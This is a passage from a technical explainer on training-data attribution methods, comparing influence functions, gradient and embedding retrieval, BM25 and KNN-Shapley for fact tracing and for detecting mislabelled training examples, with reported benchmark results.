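Li and colleagues suggest several reasons why influence functions do badly. One is that a large model's loss is nearly flat in most directions, so the inverse of the damped Hessian is close to a constant multiple of the identity matrix, and dropping it changes little. This argument is incomplete, because the gradients may lie mainly in the few directions where the loss curves. With damping of 0.1, the inverse multiplies a gradient by 10 in a flat direction, but by only 0.91 in a direction with curvature 1.

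Their results suggest more directly that the effect of the Hessian depends on the approximation, since LiSSA scored almost the same as gradients with no Hessian, while DataInf often scored differently. This may explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used LiSSA, found that the Hessian hardly changed the ranking, whereas Schoenegger and Roth, who used DataInf's formula, found a negligible correlation.

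Li and colleagues also object that influence functions measure changes in parameters instead of changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data changed Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, but only the harmful data made it unsafe. This is a weak objection, since influence functions multiply the parameter change by the query's gradient. Two parameter changes of equal size can have very different effects if their directions differ.

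### Tracing a fact to its source

Fact tracing looks for the training examples that led a language model to make a factual statement. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) tested whether gradient and embedding methods could find training examples that state the fact. On their main data set, every method did worse than BM25, which doesn't use the model, even after careful tuning. The methods were much more competitive on synthetic data that stated the same fact in varied words.

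BM25 does well when the query and its source share words, but a document can share words with a query without supporting the fact in it. *FASTTRACK* (2024) describes a query about a media company's monthly audience for which BM25 ranked a correct document first, one that contradicted the query second and an unrelated one third. Rephrasing the queries sharply lowered BM25's scores. Gradient-based attribution can be just as superficial. For example, TracIn missed supporting facts when the training examples framed the question differently.

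Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) removed most of BM25's advantage in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution in language models, by planting false facts in the training data. They chose certain answers and replaced each one with a particular wrong answer in half of the training examples that had it. For instance, they replaced Italy with Canada, so one altered example says that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. After training, a model might answer that the Italian businessman Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The task is to find the altered examples behind this error, and they may have nothing in common with the query except the substitution.

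They also retrained models after deleting each method's top ten examples. For the false facts, they deleted the top ten for each altered answer. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages. LESS is a gradient method that adjusts for the optimiser and compares only the directions of gradients. The true facts come from Akyürek and colleagues' data.

| Measure | BM25 | Embedding similarity | Gradient cosine | LESS |
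|---|---|---|---|---|
| True facts: supporting examples found in the top 50 | 86.6 | 37.0 | 25.7 | 3.6 |
| True facts: correct answers after deletion | 39.3 | 40.0 | – | 29.3 |
| False facts: supporting examples found in the top 50 | 31.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 49.1 |
| False facts: false answers after deletion | 27.3 | 20.2 | 1.0 | 23.0 |

A method's success at finding supporting examples was a poor predictor of how much deleting its choices changed the model's answers. On the true facts, LESS found hardly any of the supporting examples, yet deleting its choices reduced the model's correct answers more than deleting BM25's. On the false facts, embedding similarity and gradient cosine found the same share of the altered examples, but deleting gradient cosine's top ten almost eliminated the false answers, while deleting embedding similarity's top ten left a fifth of them.

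The size of these differences is uncertain. Jiao and colleagues averaged five rounds of questions to each retrained model, but this does not remove the randomness of training, and they report no control with random deletions. The false-fact queries were those the original model got wrong in all five rounds, so retraining alone might have corrected some of them. With the smaller Pythia-1B, false answers fell to nearly the same rate with gradient cosine (12.7%) as with embedding similarity (13.3%).

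Their test on unsafe chats shows how noisy retraining can be. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and scored each method's ranking from 0 to 1. With the 8B model, embedding similarity scored 0.989 and LESS 0.627. But when they deleted each method's top 30 examples and retrained, LESS led to fewer fully unsafe answers than embedding similarity on all three data sets. On one of these, the rate was 60.0% before any deletion, 55.3% with LESS and 74.0% with embedding similarity. Embedding similarity ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly on that data set, so it would be strange if deleting them made the model less safe. Chance variation between training runs is a better explanation, and it could account for much of LESS's lead as well.

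Embedding similarity's score fell from 0.989 to 0.585 when the harmless data included refusals of unsafe requests. A refusal and a harmful answer to similar requests can have nearby embeddings, even though training on them produces opposite behaviour.

Jiao and colleagues also used the scores to choose 10,000 of 200,000 examples for fine-tuning. A version of embedding similarity that averages over all tokens beat LESS on all three tasks, though by only 0.1 points on one. LESS did no better than choosing examples at random, and no method was best at everything.

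### Stating a fact and teaching it

The passage that states a fact most clearly may not be the one the model learned it from. The model may have learned the fact from many other passages or guessed the answer from related information. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) distinguished these possibilities by measuring retrieval and influence on the same 5,415 factual queries.

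They trained a language model with eight billion parameters on C4, which contains 365 million passages from the web. They measured retrieval by the *mean reciprocal rank*, which averages one divided by the position of the first passage that states the fact. It is 1 if that passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten retrieved passages separately, and averaged how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

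"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" compares BM25 with Gecko, a text-embedding model, and with TrackStar, a gradient method introduced in the paper. TrackStar corrects the gradients, compresses them and compares only their directions. The searches covered 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, and then all of C4.

| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia: reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: rise in probability | C4: reciprocal rank | C4: rise in probability |
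|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% | 0.338 | 2.11% |
| Labels marking sentences that state the fact | – | 0.52% | – | – |

BM25 and Gecko were much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much. TrackStar's passages even had a larger effect than sentences labelled as stating the fact, so a method with a perfect retrieval score would not have had the best influence score.

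Some of TrackStar's apparent mistakes may show how the model reached its answer. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. The passage doesn't state where Shumye died, but the model may have inferred an Ethiopian city from the name. Other results look like plain errors, such as the top passage for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, which advertised a podcast about comics and games.

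The task gets much harder as the number of sentences to search grows. Earlier studies searched only about 300 distractors for each fact, and in that setting Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had a reciprocal rank of 0.401. When it searched all 19.6 million sentences, its reciprocal rank fell to 0.001. TrackStar did better, but its index of C4's gradients took 87 terabytes.

TrackStar's retrieval scores improved as models grew and trained for longer, which suggests that better models rely more on passages that state the fact. The goals of finding passages that state a fact and finding those that influence the model's prediction may therefore conflict less in larger models, though they still differed clearly in a model with eight billion parameters.

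The influence test favours gradient methods, much as a search for similar text favours neighbours, because a gradient dot product roughly estimates the effect of one small training step. A gradient method can still fail the test. When Chang and colleagues dropped TrackStar's Hessian correction and stopped scaling the gradients to length one, the passages it chose from C4 raised the probability by only 0.04%. Without the scaling, it often picked long, irrelevant passages, which tend to have large gradients. The test also measures only what the finished model would still learn from a passage, so a passage that taught the fact thoroughly early in training may have little effect. Chang and colleagues didn't retrain the model without the passages, because even one pretraining run takes so much computation.

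## Finding mislabelled training examples

Researchers can quickly test attribution scores by taking a data set whose labels they trust, changing some of the labels, and checking whether a method ranks the changed examples as the most likely to be mislabelled. The test is also close to practical use, since many developers compute these scores to audit their labels. The developer with the misread film review began by suspecting a labelling error.

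k-NN methods and influence functions look for different signs of a wrong label. A k-NN method flags an example whose label disagrees with those of its neighbours. An influence method flags an example that has a large effect on its own loss, or one that raises the loss on held-out data.

### Disagreement with the neighbours

Wilson published an early k-NN editing rule in 1972. For each training example, the rule finds the three nearest neighbours among the other examples and marks the example if most of those neighbours have a different label. It then deletes all the marked examples and gives each new query the label of its nearest remaining example. Wilson wanted a more accurate classifier, but the deleted examples can also serve as a list of suspected labelling errors.

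Wilson's rule gives only a yes or no for each example, whereas KNN-Shapley ranks the examples. For a single query, examples with the query's label score zero or higher, and examples with a different label score zero or lower. This holds for the original scores, the distance-weighted scores and the threshold version, in which every example within a fixed distance votes.

A correctly labelled unfavourable review scores zero or less for every favourable query. It still passes the audit because the developer averages its scores over many held-out queries, and it scores well for the unfavourable ones near it. A favourable review mislabelled as unfavourable lies among favourable queries, so its negative scores outweigh its positive ones. Unlike Wilson's rule, this method needs the held-out queries to be labelled correctly.

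### Effect on an example's own loss

An example's *self-influence* is its influence score when the example is also the query:

self-influence of i = (1/n) × gᵢᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

An example's self-influence score estimates how much the loss on that example would rise if the developer removed it and retrained the model. A high score suggests that the model fits the label mainly because it saw that example, as one would expect if no other example supports the label.

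For the last layer of a two-class network, self-influence is eᵢ² × hᵢᵀH⁻¹hᵢ, divided by n, where eᵢ is the network's error on the example. Because the error is squared, a review with an error of 0.8 has 1,600 times the self-influence of a review with the same embedding and an error of 0.02. The other factor, hᵢᵀH⁻¹hᵢ, is large for examples with unusual embeddings. On the three-point line from the discussion of influence functions, the far point has the smallest error but the highest self-influence, 0.035 compared with 0.022 and 0.001 for the other two.

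Koh and Liang tested self-influence on emails labelled as spam or legitimate, after flipping 10% of the labels. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first found the wrong labels sooner than checking those with the highest training loss first.

A developer with clean held-out data can instead sum each example's influence on the held-out losses and inspect the most harmful examples. This is closer to what KNN-Shapley measures, but it uses the fitted model's errors and gradients rather than a vote among nearest neighbours.

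### Changing one of the six labels

Suppose an annotator had given the nearest of the six points the label B instead of A. The query's true label is still A, and k = 3. The table shows the scores before and after the change. The last column uses Wang and Jia's version of KNN-Shapley, which divides by the number of points that actually vote.

| Distance | Label after the change | Leave-one-out effect after | KNN-Shapley before | KNN-Shapley after | Wang and Jia's version after |
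|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0 | +0.283 | −0.05 | −0.189 |
| 2 | B | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.189 |
| 3 | A | +0.333 | +0.283 | +0.283 | +0.311 |
| 4 | B | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.189 |
| 5 | A | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.228 |
| 6 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.139 |

The recursion runs from the farthest point inwards, so only the final step changes. The two nearest points now have the same label, so the nearest point's score equals the second-nearest point's score of −0.05 instead of being 1/3 higher. This changes its score from positive to negative. Its leave-one-out effect falls only to zero, from 1/3, because the point that would replace it is also labelled B.

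The B points at distances 2 and 4 also score −0.05, although their labels may be correct. The developer needs other queries to tell correct labels from wrong ones. If the point at distance 4 is correctly labelled, it should score well for nearby B queries, while the mislabelled point should have few B queries near it.

### Tests with random errors

Wang and Jia compared the two versions on 13 data sets, with k = 5 and 10% of the labels flipped at random. They first flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest scores. Since they flagged about as many examples as they had mislabelled, the share of flagged examples that were mislabelled roughly equals the share of mislabelled examples they found. Flagging at random would give about 0.10 for both.

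That rule requires knowing how many labels are wrong, which developers rarely know. The researchers therefore also tried splitting the scores into two clusters and flagging every example that scored below the lower cluster's centre. For this rule, the table gives the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the same two shares.

| Data set | Original, lowest 10% | New version, lowest 10% | Original, clusters | New version, clusters |
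|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.529 | 0.529 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| Pol | 0.685 | 0.70 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| CPU | 0.66 | 0.665 | 0.57 | 0.604 |
| Creditcard | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.244 |
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.043 | 0.043 |

With the lowest-10% rule, the new version did better on seven of the 13 data sets and tied on the other six, but its largest gain was 0.015. All the scores under this rule are multiples of 0.005, which is consistent with 200 flipped labels per data set. If so, the largest gain was three more errors found. Scores varied far more between data sets than between versions. For the cat and dog photographs, Wang and Jia used embeddings from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and more than four-fifths of those flagged had correct labels.

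Not knowing the error rate also lowered the score more than using the older formula did. On MNIST, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.53 when the cut-off came from the clusters instead of the known error rate. A developer might do better to check labels from the bottom of the ranking upwards and stop when errors become rare.

Weighting votes by distance appears to help more. Wang and colleagues also flipped 10% of the labels in 13 data sets and used k = 5. They measured the chance that a mislabelled example scores below a correctly labelled one, which is 0.5 for random scores. Their exact weighted scores beat the original KNN-Shapley on every data set. Part of the gain may come from the weighted version's different utility, which counts only whether the predicted label is right. They also tested this utility without weights, so readers can separate the two effects.

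| Data set | Original KNN-Shapley | New utility, equal votes | New utility, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 0.867 | 0.929 | 0.956 |
| Fraud | 0.556 | 0.547 | 0.751 |
| MNIST | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.684 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| DBPedia | 0.968 | 0.902 | 1.000 |

The new utility accounted for all of the gain on CIFAR-10 and most of it on the CPU data set. On MNIST, the new utility did worse than guessing until the votes were weighted. With the same utility, weighted votes beat equal votes on 12 of the 13 data sets and tied on CIFAR-10, so the weights seem to help.

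Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to how distance weights treat correctly labelled examples near a class boundary. Such an example can be among a query's k nearest neighbours but have a different label from the query. Equal votes lower its score as much as that of a mislabelled example right next to the query, while distance weights lower it less because it is probably farther away. This fits their finding that the weighted scores stayed steadier as k grew and the vote included more distant examples.

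### Comparison with retraining

In *Scalability vs. Utility*, Jia and colleagues compared KNN-Shapley with methods that use the model under study. Two of these estimate the model's Shapley values by adding training examples in random orders. One retrains the model as it adds examples, and the other takes a single gradient step for each. Jia and colleagues also computed leave-one-out effects, both by retraining the model and by using k-NN.

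| Data | Model under study | Labels flipped | Features for k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Three-layer convolutional network | 10% | MobileNet trained on ImageNet |
| Spam | Naive Bayes, a simple probability model | 20% | Features supplied with the data |
| Flowers | Logistic regression on Inception-V3 features | 10% | Features supplied with the data |

For each method, Jia and colleagues checked the lowest-scoring examples first and plotted the share of wrong labels found against the share of data checked. KNN-Shapley found the wrong labels with the fewest checks on all three data sets, and both sampling methods did better than leave-one-out. KNN-Shapley was also much faster to compute than the sampling methods, which in the researchers' experience could handle only about a thousand examples, even for simple models.

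They then repeated the Fashion-MNIST test with embeddings from five image networks. The choice of network made little difference to KNN-Shapley, while k-NN leave-one-out scores did about as badly as random checking for all five. This may be because, as in the six-point example, the neighbour that replaces a removed point can hide that point's wrong label.

These results don't show that k-NN beats influence functions, because Jia and colleagues did not test influence functions. They describe influence functions as a way to approximate leave-one-out effects, but their leave-one-out score was the change in held-out accuracy, which is often zero when a single example is removed. Self-influence measures the change in loss on the example itself, which can be large even if no held-out prediction changes. A fair comparison would run self-influence, KNN-Shapley and the plain training loss on the same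 flipped labels.

All of these tests also flip labels at random, which favours neighbour methods. A randomly chosen example usually has correctly labelled neighbours, so its flipped label differs from theirs. Human annotators, however, are more likely to make mistakes on ambiguous examples, and to repeat those mistakes on similar ones.

### Errors that neighbours miss

A rare but correctly labelled example can look just like a mislabelled one. Suppose the film data contain only three favourable reviews that open with a complaint, and the nearest neighbours of each are hostile reviews that open the same way. Wilson's rule would delete all three. If the developer's network misclassified the query because it was trained on too few such reviews, deleting them would make the problem worse.

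Self-influence has the same weakness. A mislabelled review with an error of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.64, while a correctly labelled but unusual review with an error of 0.4 has a squared error of 0.16. If the unusual review's embedding makes the second factor four times as large, the two reviews have equal self-influence, and a person has to read them to tell which label is wrong.

Jia and colleagues had a related problem finding *watermarks*, unusual images that someone adds to a training set with chosen labels to recognise a model trained on it later. In a set of 10,000 images built from handwritten digits, 10% were watermarks. Average KNN-Shapley scores did not separate them well, because ordinary digits also scored low for some queries. Ranking the images by their highest score for any query worked better than every other method they tried. Using the highest score might also protect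 a rare correct review, if the held-out data contain at least one favourable review like it.

Errors that are consistent within a region cause the opposite problem. If twenty near-copies of a favourable review all have the wrong label, each copy's nearest neighbours are other copies with the same label, so Wilson's rule keeps them all. It may even delete a correctly labelled review near them. Self-influence also misses the mislabelled copies, because it estimates the effect of removing one copy at a time.

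Correctly labelled held-out data can expose such a group. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 reviews, each copy had a KNN-Shapley value of about −0.025 for a correctly labelled query. If the same annotator had mislabelled the query, each copy would score about +0.026, and the errors would look like useful data. Influence on held-out loss changes sign in the same way, so neither method can correct a mistake that the held-out labels share.

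The embedding can also hide errors. When a network is trained until it fits a wrong label, it tends to move that example's embedding towards the wrong class, where the neighbours agree with the label. Jia and colleagues avoided this in their image tests by using embeddings trained on other data, so their results don't show how well k-NN works with an embedding trained on the mislabelled data. Influence scores from the finished network can also miss memorised errors, though TracIn's scores, which add up gradients during training, may still reveal them.

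### Useful scores for a different model

Filtering training data with a k-NN model can improve a different kind of model. Jia and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST to classify digits from another collection, USPS. They scored the training images against 1,000 USPS digits and kept only those with positive scores. Accuracy on other USPS digits rose from 31.7% to 47.0% when the scores came from KNN-Shapley, and to 44.9% when they were Shapley values estimated by retraining the logistic regression.

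Yet KNN-Shapley can be a poor guide to which examples matter to a particular network. Jia and colleagues estimated the Shapley values of 1,000 training images for a small neural network, using a slower method with a guaranteed limit on its error. The data mixed ordinary digits with digits altered to fool a network, and the queries were all altered digits. The k-NN scores, computed from the network's own embeddings, had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with these estimates. The correlation rose to 0.22 when they grouped the images by estimated value and compared group averages. Errors in the estimates may explain some of the disagreement, but with correlations this low, there is little reason to treat a k-NN score as an example's contribution to the network.

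For the misread film review, a low score is a good reason to check a training label, and a wrong label is worth correcting whether or not it caused the mistake. To find out whether it did, the developer has to retrain the network with the corrected label and try the query again, preferably over several runs.
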